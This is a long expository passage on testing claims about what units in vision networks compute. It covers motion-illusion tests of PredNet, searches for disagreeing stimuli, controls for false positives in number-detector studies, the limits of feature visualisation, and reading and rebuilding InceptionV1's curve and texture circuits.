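| Greyscale Rotating Snakes | Counterclockwise | No rotation | No rotation in any |
| Coloured Fraser–Wilcox illusion | Clockwise | Clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 counterclockwise |
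| Gradient bars on different backgrounds | Direction follows luminance | Direction follows contrast | Mixed, with a slight trend towards contrast |

The gradient bars separate a contrast account from a luminance account. A bar that fades from blue to black is always brighter at the blue end, but the end with higher contrast depends on the background. It is the blue end on a black background and the black end on a blue background. Changing the background therefore reverses the contrast account's prediction but not the luminance account's. In the original team's network, the predicted motion always went towards the end with more contrast.

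When Kirubeswaran and Storrs reduced the illusion to pairs of neighbouring bars, the original team's network produced significant motion for three of four coloured pairs and two of four grey ones, always in the direction people see. The retrained networks disagreed with one another even on these pairs. Kirubeswaran and Storrs also looked inside the original team's network for the delays between responses to different elements that other researchers had found in macaque neurons, but they found no simple delay.

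People also vary in how they see these illusions, so variation between networks is not strong evidence against them by itself. In a study of an older illusion of this family, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it go the other way or saw it alternate. The greyscale result is stronger evidence, because ten further networks trained only on greyscale video also failed to produce the rotation, so unfamiliarity with grey images does not explain the failure.

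Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest a more mundane explanation for some of the motion. As the network extrapolates, it may lose the low-contrast parts of an image before the high-contrast parts. The picture would then fade from one end of a gradient to the other, and software that measures movement between frames would register the fading as motion. They add that this explanation fits the gradients better than the Rotating Snakes and does not explain the greyscale failure.

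Newer motion networks do little better. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks that estimate motion between frames in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* They also showed the networks sequences in which the whole picture jumped slightly, because eye movements strengthen the illusion in people. They scored each output from 1 (motion in the direction people see) to −1 (motion in the opposite direction).

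The controls included a ring that really rotated. One network produced almost no motion even for that, so we can't learn anything about illusions from its failure on the still pictures. Most of the others got the real rotation right but scored near zero on the still pictures. Only a network called Dual partly matched people. It combines a pathway that measures the motion of brightness patterns with one that learns more complex motion cues from colour video. With small jumps, its scores were positive for the greyscale and blue–yellow pictures and near zero for their rearranged controls. For red–green pictures, which people also see turning counterclockwise, its scores were often negative.

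With ten networks and many conditions, some combination was likely to score well by chance. Rosario and colleagues therefore tested the networks on a second set of pictures, for which other researchers had recorded what people saw. Dual again came closest to people's perception, though its score was not always positive. Two of the other networks still matched much less closely than Dual after being retrained on its data, so the training data alone don't explain Dual's closer match.

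Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, used a different illusion, in which a striped patch travels along one path while its stripes drift sideways. People who view it out of the corner of the eye see the patch veer off course. The controls included patches that really follow the path people see. If a network represented the scene as people see it, its activity for the illusion should resemble its activity for those controls. In every video network tested, the activity instead reflected the physical path. Maechler and Soni point out that similar mechanisms require similar representations, so a mismatch counts against a shared mechanism, but a match wouldn't establish one because different mechanisms can produce similar representations.

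PredNet did match human perception on the coloured Rotating Snakes, but many accounts predict that match. On stimuli that separate those accounts, the results mostly counted against the one in which PredNet works like human vision.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

People chose all these stimuli by guessing what might go wrong. An optimiser can search for others by looking for the image x at which the unit's activation, u(x), differs most from the value the target computation gives, t(x).

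1. Write t as a program that takes the same pixels as the network, and fit any constant on separate images.
2. Set the limits of the search, such as the range of contrasts, from the written claim.
3. Start from many images, including noise and photographs. Change the pixels step by step in the direction that increases u − t, then run a separate search for t − u. The first finds images to which the unit responds too strongly, and the second finds images to which it responds too weakly. ReLU passes back no gradient while the unit is silent, so the first search should use the value before ReLU until the unit fires.
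4. Compare the largest difference with the allowed error. If it is larger, the claim is false as written.
5. Look for what the worst images have in common, write that down as a rival r(x), and search for images on which t and r disagree. Then show those to the unit.

If the unit is network C and the target is contrast, the difference between them is twice the brightness of the darker pixel. The difference is zero at (3, 0) but grows as b brightens, so the search's first step takes it away from the stimuli in the misleading tuning experiment. It reaches (3, 3), where the difference is 6. If brightness can go up to 10, the worst case is (10, 10), where the difference is 20. The response to two equally bright pixels is what someone needs to see to guess that the unit adds. The search finds no difference for network B, whose output is right everywhere.

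Wang and Simoncelli (2008) used a variant in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare models of human perception. They raised or lowered one model's response as far as possible while holding the other's fixed. To test a unit this way, the experimenter holds t constant and tries to change u. For example, the pairs (2, 0), (3, 1) and (9, 7) all have a contrast of 2, but C gives 2, 4 and 16. Any sizeable change in u refutes the claim and produces a series of images that have the same t but differ in whatever else drives the unit.

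Golan and colleagues searched for images that two classifiers label differently. Suppose they want an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3. In its simplest form, their score is the smaller of two probabilities, the one A assigns to 7 and the one B assigns to 3. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. An image therefore scores high only if each network gives a high probability to the label intended for that network. The search started from noise, followed the gradient and had to reach a score of at least 0.75. It can fail, and it must fail if both networks assign exactly the same images to the two digits.

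They then showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, the images often didn't look like anything to people, which is evidence against both networks as models of human vision. A separating stimulus guarantees that at least one account is wrong, but both may be.

Images chosen to make models disagree can separate them much better than ordinary test sets. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models that predict how similar people will judge two faces to be. All six had come close to the best score that the noise in people's judgements allowed. On images chosen for disagreement, one model was clearly ahead, and the same model won on a second set made from a different starting point. The paper also warns against treating accuracy on such a set as an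 absolute grade, since it contains the images on which models do badly.

Separating rival accounts of a unit requires searching for images on which their predictions disagree, and maximising the unit's activation does not replace that search. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generated images that maximise a model's predicted responses for different regions of the visual cortex. The images for V1 and V2, two neighbouring early regions, were not always distinguishable. If the most activating images for two accounts look alike, other images are needed to tell the accounts apart.

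A search may find nothing because it is a bad search, so it needs to be tested on a case with a known answer. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes such a test for a method that synthesises preferred stimuli. The method recovered the striped patches that models of simple and complex cells were built to prefer, and different starting points gave different phases for the complex cell. An equivalent test for a disagreement search would replace the unit with a rival, such as a sum of rectified filters, and check whether the search finds the contrasts at which the rival's response differs from the energy model's.

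An optimiser that can change every pixel tends to produce strange images full of fine-grained noise. Tiny changes had a large effect on unit 3b:379, so a pixel search would probably refute any exact claim about it but reveal little about how it responds to photographs.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to control this. Given the distribution of natural images, p(x), and a score, s(x), they look for the distribution closest to p whose average score reaches a chosen level. This distribution is proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)), where β sets how strongly the score counts. They draw images from it with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and steer those steps with the gradient of the score.

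Their score was the activation of a feature in DINOv3, a large vision model, but the size of the disagreement between u and t could replace it. Suppose 90% of natural images give a disagreement of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the share of images with a disagreement of 3 rises from 1% to about 15%, and with β = 3 it rises to about 97%. The sample still contains only natural images, but in different proportions.

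The diffusion model only approximates that distribution, and Zhou and colleagues stress that there is a trade-off between realism and a high score. It therefore makes sense to run the search at several values of β and report the largest disagreement at each. If the error passes 5% while the images still look like photographs, the claim about channel 40 is false, because it covers photographs. If the error passes 5% only once the images have turned to noise, the claim has not been refuted within its stated range, and the experimenter has learned roughly where that range ends.

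## Controls for false positives

The tests of the curve detectors began with one unit chosen in advance. More often, researchers test every unit in a layer and keep those that pass. Some of the units that pass will lack the property, and the right control depends on why they passed.

### Luck in a large layer

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels at 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 units. If an experimenter tested each unit for a preferred number of dots at p < 0.01, about 433 would pass by chance even if none had a preference.

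The tuning curves of those 433 units would look convincing. Suppose the pictures show 16 different numbers of dots and the responses are pure noise. Each unit's average response will still be highest for one of the 16 numbers, typically about 1.8 standard errors above the unit's mean. The experimenter calls that number the unit's preference, then averages the curves of all the units that prefer, say, 8. The noise cancels out at the other numbers but not at 8, because the experimenter chose these units for their high responses there. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the pooled curve is 1 at 8 and close to 0 everywhere else, with small error bars.

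Held-out stimuli remove this effect. The experimenter uses half of the images to select the units and their preferred numbers, and the other half to draw the curves. The pooled curve of units that passed the test by chance is then flat, and only about 4 of the 433 would pass again. A stricter threshold of p < 0.00000023, which is 0.01 divided by the number of units, also works. It makes even one chance pass unlikely, though it also excludes units with weak but real preferences.

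The figure of 433 false positives is an average, and a single experiment may produce far more or far fewer. All 169 positions in a channel share their weights and neighbouring positions see overlapping patches, so units tend to pass the test by chance in groups. To find out how many can pass by chance, the experimenter can shuffle the number labels across the images, rerun the whole analysis, including the pooled curves, and repeat this a thousand times. Shuffling also avoids the assumptions of standard tests, which rectified activations don't fit because many of them are exactly zero.

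None of this helps if the pictures with more dots also differ in some other way, because the held-out pictures will differ in the same way.

### Units tuned to the number of dots

Some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, asked whether similar units would appear in a network that had learned only to recognise objects. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots.

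It is impossible to vary the number of dots and nothing else. Total area is the number of dots times the area of each, so if the number changes, at least one of the areas must change too. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of pictures. In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the second set, the dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total and kept the same average distance from one another. In the third, the shapes varied, and for numbers above 4 the outline enclosing them all stayed the same size. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* sets out how such quantities depend on the number and size of the dots. For the first two sets, the geometry gives:

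| Set | Dots | Area of each dot (pixels) | Total area (pixels) | Total edge length (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 154 | 616 | 176 |
| Standard | 16 | 154 | 2,463 | 704 |
| Equal total area | 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 246 |
| Equal total area | 16 | 75 | 1,200 | 491 |

Fixing the total area of the dots still lets their total edge length vary. A unit that added up the contrast at every edge would respond more to 16 dots than to 4 in both sets, but the increase would be fourfold in one set and twofold in the other. The evidence that a unit responds to number is therefore that its response is the same across the sets.

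Nasr and colleagues made 7 pictures for each combination of 16 numbers and three sets, 336 in all. They ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit in the last convolutional layer to test whether average responses differed by more than the scatter within groups would produce. They counted a unit as number-selective if the number of dots had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but the set and the interaction between set and number did not. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Their pooled response curves peaked at the preferred number, fell gradually on both sides and became more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as those of monkey neurons do.

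The team also trained a small second network to detect, from the selected units' responses alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. The network was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On trials it got wrong, the units' response to their preferred number averaged 91% of the level on correct trials.

If no unit responded to either the number of dots or the stimulus set, about 370 would still meet the criterion by chance, a tenth of the number that did. Pooling units that met it by chance would also produce an isolated spike rather than the gradual slope observed, so something that changes gradually with the number of dots must have driven these responses.

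A unit selected as tuned to a number need not have a peak in its response. Of the selected units, 1,110 preferred 1 dot and 133 preferred 30, together more than a third, and at either end of the range a peak can't be distinguished from a slope. Nasr and colleagues looked for units with a steady slope and found that they made up only 0.5% of the layer, but they counted a unit only if a straight line explained more than half of the variation in its tuning curve. A response proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dots, falls at every step. A unit with that response would still count as tuned to 1, because a straight line explains only about 46% of its variation over these 16 numbers.

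### What happened with more pictures

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more pictures. With 20 pictures for each combination instead of 7, the share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also ran the original 336-picture test on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. In that network, 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained one, and their pooled curves looked just as much like those of monkey neurons.

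Zhang and Wu concluded that the number-selective units were an artefact of using too few pictures for so many units. Their results are damaging, but this explanation doesn't quite work. The ANOVA tests each unit separately, so a bigger layer has more units that pass by chance, but not a higher percentage of them. Units that responded to neither the number nor the set would pass at a rate of about 1% however many pictures there were. A share of zero is below that rate, which means that nearly every unit was failing the other half of the criterion because its response depended on which set a picture came from.

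The criterion treats a nonsignificant difference as no difference, so units pass more easily when there is little data. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two of the sets by a fifth of the standard deviation of its responses. With 7 pictures per combination (112 per set), the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and the unit passes, but with 80 per combination (1,280 per set), it is about 5 standard errors and the unit fails. With the small sample, units that respond to area or density can pass. A large enough sample would lead to rejecting a good number detector over a difference too small to matter.

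It would be better to state in advance how much the response may differ between sets, and then test whether the difference is smaller. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer complained that Zhang and Wu gave no effect sizes, which would have shown how large the differences were. The 0.01 threshold applies to the units tested, so in the original experiment chance could account for about 10% of the units selected, rather than the 1% the same reviewer thought likely.

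A network can pass the test even when the test uses many pictures. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots in such pictures. In that network, 68.4% of the last layer's units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 pictures per combination. But when dot sizes varied by 50% more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, staying high only for numbers up to 4. The network had learned to ignore the differences between the three sets, but not to count accurately under other changes.

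Dots look very different from photographs, so perhaps the original network could represent number but not in dots. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) used computer-generated pictures of everyday objects for both training and testing, with 16,000 test pictures. In a network trained to recognise the objects, 0.39% of units met the criterion, again fewer than expected by chance. In a network trained to name the number of objects, only 19 units (0.05%) met it. Yet this network's average score across three test sets was 0.57, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the 16 numbers would give about 0.06. Besides picking out units that can't judge number, the test evidently misses networks that can.

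Two other results weaken the evidence from the 81% accuracy. Brandes and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which decoding number in realistic pictures from units selected with dots was no better than chance, and leaving out the number-selective units improved the decoding. Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only the units that best matched behaviour and found that the number detectors were not critical to how the whole population represents number. The selected units carry information about number, but many other units may carry as much.

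Yu, Su and colleagues report some evidence on the other side in *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*. They compared units' preferred numbers for separate dots and for connected ones in AlexNet and another classifier, VGG16. This is a good way to distinguish the two explanations, because a line joining two dots turns two objects into one but adds edge length. A count of objects should therefore go down, while a sum over edges should go up. They conclude that trained networks encode the number that people perceive. Even so, the evidence as a whole supports only the claim that these units respond differently to different numbers of dots in pictures like those used to select them.

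### What an untrained network can refute

In 2021 Kim and colleagues also reported number-tuned units in an untrained network. Zhang and Wu considered number detectors in a random network absurd and concluded that the test was faulty, but Kim and colleagues took them as evidence that a sense of number can arise from the wiring of a visual system before any learning. Nasr and Nieder accepted the finding in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), and added that the untrained units' preferences lie more towards the extremes of the range and their responses are more variable than after training.

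A match in an untrained network refutes the claim that training produced the property. It doesn't show that the units lack the property, because random weights can also implement computations. For example, if a rectified unit receives two pixels through random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the weights will have opposite signs half the time, and the unit will then compute a rough one-sided contrast. Peaked responses arise just as easily. If n is the number of dots, the unit ReLU(10 − ReLU(n − 10) − ReLU(10 − n)) responds most to 10 dots, though one of its inputs only rises with n and the other only falls. If n is instead the total edge length, the same unit is tuned to edge length. Testing whether an untrained unit responds to number or to something that accompanies it therefore takes the same stimuli as testing a trained unit.

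A decoder can also do better than chance on an untrained network. In an abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Lee, Park and Paik report training a simple readout on an AlexNet with fixed random weights. The readout sorted small photographs into ten categories with 35% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. So when a decoder does better than chance on a trained network, the useful comparison is with the same decoder on an untrained one.

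Comparing a trained network with a random one is useful because random networks have only some kinds of selectivity. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports units selective for faces in such networks, and controls with scrambled pictures indicated that these units responded to whole faces rather than local parts. The experimenters tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for 39. Selectivity in a trained network for one of the other 961 would be much better evidence of learning.

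The comparison also depends on the stimuli. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) found that trained and untrained versions of AlexNet differ in how groups of units represent number in real-world scenes, so a match on dots doesn't extend to photographs. A match before training also doesn't mean that the same units later perform the number task. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023), units tuned to number before any training on number changed considerably once that training began.

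Researchers can randomize a network by drawing new weights or by shuffling the trained ones. Zhang and Wu drew new weights from a uniform distribution and, in another network, from a normal one. This changes both the arrangement of the weights and the mix of large and small values. Another abstract from the 2020 meeting, by Kim's group, describes shuffling a trained AlexNet's weights within each convolutional layer, which keeps every value and destroys only the arrangement. If a property survives shuffling but disappears with new random weights, it depends on the mix of values and not on any pattern that the network learned. Both methods require testing several random networks, because results may differ from one to the next.

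Sparse autoencoders need the same baseline. Photographs already contain edges and textures, and random filters preserve much of that structure, so an autoencoder fitted to a random network may well find features that look meaningful. To test Gorton's curve features this way, an experimenter would fit an autoencoder with the same settings to an InceptionV1 with shuffled weights and show that network the same drawn curves. Only features clearly sharper in the trained network would be evidence of something InceptionV1 learned.

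### Randomising one layer at a time

Using an untrained network as a control removes all the effects of training at once, whereas Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, removed them in stages. In macaques, neurons in the visual area V2 respond more to natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies, but neurons in V1, the preceding area, do not. Laskar and colleagues tested whether the first two layers of a version of AlexNet differ in the same way, using 225 texture images from 15 families and 225 matching noise images.

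Their measure was (t − s)/(t + s), where t is a unit's response to the textures and s is its response to the noise. It is 0 when the two responses are equal, and 0.18 when the texture response is about 1.4 times the noise response.

| Condition | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque neurons (V1 and V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| Trained network | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Second layer randomised | −0.04 | 0.05 |
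| Both layers randomised | −0.02 | 0.01 |

With both layers randomised, the texture preference almost disappears, so the layout of the network doesn't explain it. A small preference remains if only the second layer is randomised and the first keeps its learned filters, but most of the effect requires learned weights in both. These results are averages over 100 sets of random weights.

Laskar and colleagues also tested the network without local response normalisation, a step similar to divisive normalisation. The match with the brain became only slightly worse, which counts against a claim that texture selectivity in this network depends on that step. Unlike randomising weights, removing a component leaves other weights that were learned while it was present. Without retraining, a large drop in the match may therefore only mean that the later weights were fitted to different inputs. After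 retraining, other parts may have taken over the component's role, which could explain a small drop.

The study also shows how much selection can improve a match. With 103 randomly chosen second-layer units, the distance from the V2 data across the 15 texture families was 0.37. When Laskar and colleagues picked the 103 units that fitted best, it fell to 0.03. Picking first-layer units in the same way left a distance of 0.61, so selection does not make every layer fit. But first-layer units hardly distinguish textures from noise, so they are a weak control. Stricter controls would be to choose the units using ten of the families and predict the V2 data for the other five, or to make the same selection from a randomised second layer.

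### Bias in the method

Even with good stimuli and an untrained baseline, the choice of measure can decide the result. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in AlexNet and got divergent estimates. As an extreme example, suppose one image in a thousand shows a dog, and a unit's average activation is 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else. An index of the same form as the texture measure gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, which looks highly selective. But the average of 1 could come from a response of 100 to one in a hundred of the other images and 0 to the rest. In a collection of 100,000 images, the 999 strongest responses would then all be to images without dogs. Precision, the share of the top images that show a dog, would be zero. An experimenter who computes both measures and reports the better one has produced the result by choosing the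 measure, so the written claim should also name the measure.

Feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible, has a different bias. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes these images the way it processes photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one category, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. At every earlier layer, they compared the activations for photographs of a category with those for the category's synthesised image. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different categories score 0.

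Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats were about as similar to the synthesised cat as to photographs of aeroplanes. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That claim is a little stronger than the experiment supports. The comparison covers every unit in a layer, including the many that respond to background, and a synthesised image has no natural background. A more direct test would compare only the units that contribute most to the category unit's activation. The experiment also concerns category units at the end of the network, and a curve detector has far fewer layers before it in which the processing could diverge. Still, the experiment shows that a recognisable synthesised image isn't evidence that photographs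 activate the unit through the same processing.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what such images can reveal. In their setting, a visualisation gives the user the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with both activation values, and the user has to predict the unit's activation for other images. A user who ignores what the visualisation shows can always guess halfway between the two values and be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of using the visualisation is guaranteed to do better, or even to determine correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

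Visualising the images that give a unit's lowest and highest activations can fail to identify what it computes, even if the unit is a simple weighted sum. Let a and b be two pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and compare a unit that computes 0.9a + 0.1b with one that computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both have their lowest activation, 0, when the pixels are black, and their highest, 1, when both are white, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only under strong assumptions. For example, if the unit is a weighted sum of a single input, the two extremes determine it completely. If its activation is known to change slowly enough as the image changes, they determine at least whether a new image's activation is closer to the lowest or the highest.

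These results are about guarantees, so they don't mean that visualisations usually mislead. However, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can alter a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing how it handles ordinary images. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit.

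### Choosing controls

| Control | Rival excluded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out stimuli for the tuning curves | Peaks created by selecting units | More images, or less data for each step |
| Shuffled stimulus labels | Units that pass by luck, including groups of units that are lucky together | Many reruns of the analysis, but no new images |
| Several stimulus sets, with a stated limit on how far responses may differ | Units that respond to area, density or edges | Careful design, and enough images to measure small differences |
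| A wider range of stimulus values | Steady slopes mistaken for peaks at the end of the range | A few more stimuli |
| Several untrained networks | The claim that training produced the property | Little, since nothing needs training |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Effects of the mix of weight values alone | Little, but requires the trained weights |
| One layer randomised at a time | The claim that a given layer's learned weights are unnecessary | Many random draws for each layer |
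| A component removed, with and without retraining | The claim that the property depends on that component | Up to a full training run for each component |
| The same units selected from a randomised layer | A good match that comes from choosing the best units | One more selection and fit |
| A second measure of selectivity, named in advance | A result that depends on the choice of measure | Almost none |
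| Layer-by-layer comparison of synthesised images and photographs | A visualisation that activates the unit by an unusual route | A set of photographs that activate the unit, and access to every earlier layer |

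## Reading the computation from the weights and rebuilding it

Network A adds two rectified differences, while network B has only one. No test of their responses can distinguish them, but anyone who can see the weights can do so immediately. In a trained vision network, however, a single unit can have thousands of incoming weights, most of them from units whose function is also unknown.

### Tracing a unit back to the pixels

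Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe the methods that their group used on InceptionV1. Put in order, they amount to this:

1. Take the unit's incoming weights. In a convolutional layer, each input channel has a small grid of them, say 5 × 5, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight at the top left means that the input channel excites the unit when it is active above and to the left of the unit's centre.
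2. Rank the input channels by the overall size of their grids and keep the largest.
3. Find out what each of those channels responds to. Voss and colleagues use a feature visualisation as a channel's name, much as a programmer names a variable. Such images can mislead, so the names need checking with photographs and drawings.
4. Group the channels whose grids have the same layout. Non-negative matrix factorisation does this automatically. It approximates all the grids with a few shared spatial patterns, and gives each channel a positive or zero share in each pattern.
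5. Compare the arrangement of excitation and inhibition with the one that the target computation requires.
6. Repeat the process for the input channels until you reach the pixels.

Following every path through several layers soon becomes unmanageable, so Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of successive layers, ignoring the ReLUs between them. The resulting "expanded weights" link a unit directly to units several layers back.

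This shortcut gives the wrong result for both networks because it leaves out the rectification that turns a difference into a contrast. In network A, pixel a reaches the output with a weight of 1 through one hidden unit and −1 through the other, so its expanded weight is 0. The expanded weight of b is also 0, so the output seems to depend on neither pixel. In network B, the expanded weights are 1 and −1, so the network seems to compute a − b.

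### Units that resemble complex cells

InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, contains many Gabor filters. Each responds to a small patch of stripes at one orientation and phase, much like a simple cell. Some units in the second layer, conv2d1, are more like complex cells. They respond to an edge at one orientation, largely regardless of its exact position or which side is dark.

The weights show why it doesn't matter which side is dark. Most of the Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite weights, and a complex-cell-like unit receives excitation from both members of a pair. If one filter gives C cos φ for a grating of contrast C and phase φ, the pair gives ReLU(C cos φ) + ReLU(−C cos φ), which is |C cos φ|. Network A uses the same method on a difference between pixels instead of a filter's output.

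One pair is not enough, because |C cos φ| still falls to zero at two phases in each cycle. Adding excitation from a second pair a quarter-cycle away gives four evenly spaced filters, whose rectified sum varies much less with phase. Between the two layers, InceptionV1 also keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which adds some tolerance to position, and then applies normalisation.

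The energy model squares the filter outputs before adding them, whereas these weights only add rectified outputs. ReLU units can approximate a square, but this takes several copies of the same filter with different thresholds. The energy model could therefore fit only if conv2d0 contains such copies. Otherwise, the circuit fits Hubel and Wiesel's older proposal of a plain sum.

The constant that each unit adds before ReLU also matters, because it can let a unit that squares nothing pass the contrast test in the claim about channel 40. Suppose the rectified filters sum to 1 at 25% contrast and 2 at 50%, and the constant is −2/3. The unit's response then rises from 1/3 to 4/3, so doubling the contrast quadruples the response, as the energy model predicts. Given this constant, a better test is at about 17% contrast, where the unit outputs zero but the energy model predicts 11% of the response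 at 50%, a gap of more than twice the allowed error.

### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in the fourth layer, mixed3a, that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. The researchers had not expected these units, so they could not simply read a familiar algorithm into the weights.

Each unit prefers one orientation, which could come about in two ways. The unit might combine texture detectors that have no preferred orientation, with one kind on each side of the boundary. The grids of weights should then be positive on one side and negative on the other. Or the unit might combine units that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, in which case the grids should contain a positive stripe along the boundary.

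Most of the strongest weights fitted the first account. Most inputs to unit 110 excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, or the reverse. The same two groups of input units fed all the detectors, with the spatial pattern rotated to match each detector's orientation.

A factorisation into two groups returns two groups whatever the weights are, so the researchers had to test the groups another way. They measured the weighted sum of each group's activations on single-frequency textures rotated to different angles. One sum responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both changed little with rotation. This is strong evidence about the algorithm because it shows that the earlier layer contains the intermediate quantities and that the weights combine them with the right signs. However, each quantity is a weighted sum of several units' activations, so it would be wrong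 to assign it to a single unit.

Unit 181 of conv2d2, the third layer, looked like an exception because it responds to a contrast between textures. The second account therefore predicts a positive stripe in its weights to detector 70, but its weights matched those of the high-frequency group. InceptionV1 passes signals through a narrow layer just before mixed3a, which might have produced such tidy groups by itself. However, the researchers also found the two groups in AlexNet and two other networks, including networks without that narrow layer.

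Reading the weights can also suggest new stimuli to test. The high-frequency group seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the detectors' feature visualisations. An experimenter could therefore test whether a smooth green area next to a smooth grey one activates a detector that supposedly responds to texture.

In the next layer, mixed3b, many of the units these detectors excite respond to object boundaries. Detectors for fine texture on the left and detectors for fine texture on the right both excite unit 345, so its expanded weights from the texture units cancel, as network A's did, even though fine texture strongly affects it.

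### Curves from edges and lines

Drawings had shown that roundness affects unit 3b:379, but not how the unit combines signals from earlier layers. According to Rohin Shah, who summarised this research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Gabor filters feed units that detect rudimentary lines. Those feed units that detect lines and early curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors in mixed3b.

The weights in the last step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, are the easiest to interpret. Olah and colleagues show the 5 × 5 grid of weights from an early curve unit in mixed3a to a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The early unit for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc. When the two units' orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are larger at the end of the arc that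 better matches the early unit. A unit that responded only to orientation would not need this arrangement, so the weights are evidence against that explanation, which the drawings of corners were meant to test.

The inhibition also explains a difference between layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that the curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a response they call an echo. The units in mixed3b have no echo. Suppose each early unit responds with 1 to its preferred curve and 0.3 to the opposite one. If a later unit subtracts the opposite early unit's activation from that of the early unit with the same preferred curve, it gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the preferred curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite curve, which ReLU sets to zero.

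These examples are tidier than the network as a whole. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the circuit with four curve detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. Because the family is symmetric, a fairer test could read the weights of one detector, rotate them to predict the weights of the other nine, and report the error for all nine.

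### Rebuilding the curve circuit by hand

The group also checked its understanding by writing a curve circuit from scratch. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. According to Shah, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many of its units are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces the number of parameters to explain about 50-fold, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000.

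*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial curve units with InceptionV1's on drawn curves. The artificial units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. Because nobody fitted the artificial units' weights to InceptionV1's responses, this agreement is much more impressive than it would be for a trained copy. However, Shah notes that the artificial circuit, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures, so it lacks whatever provides that robustness.

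A rebuilt circuit that matches the original only in its output may itself be a mimic. Suppose networks A and B produce the same outputs by different computations. If someone mistakes B's computation for A's and builds A by hand as a check, the rebuilt network will match B on every input and seem to confirm the mistake.

*Curve Circuits* opens by comparing the final curve units in InceptionV1 and the artificial circuit, which doesn't by itself rule out this kind of mistake. The artificial circuit contains lines and early curves because someone put them there. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses them comes from its own weights and from tests of its earlier units. The rebuild adds evidence that the described steps are enough to produce approximately the right tuning for plain drawings.

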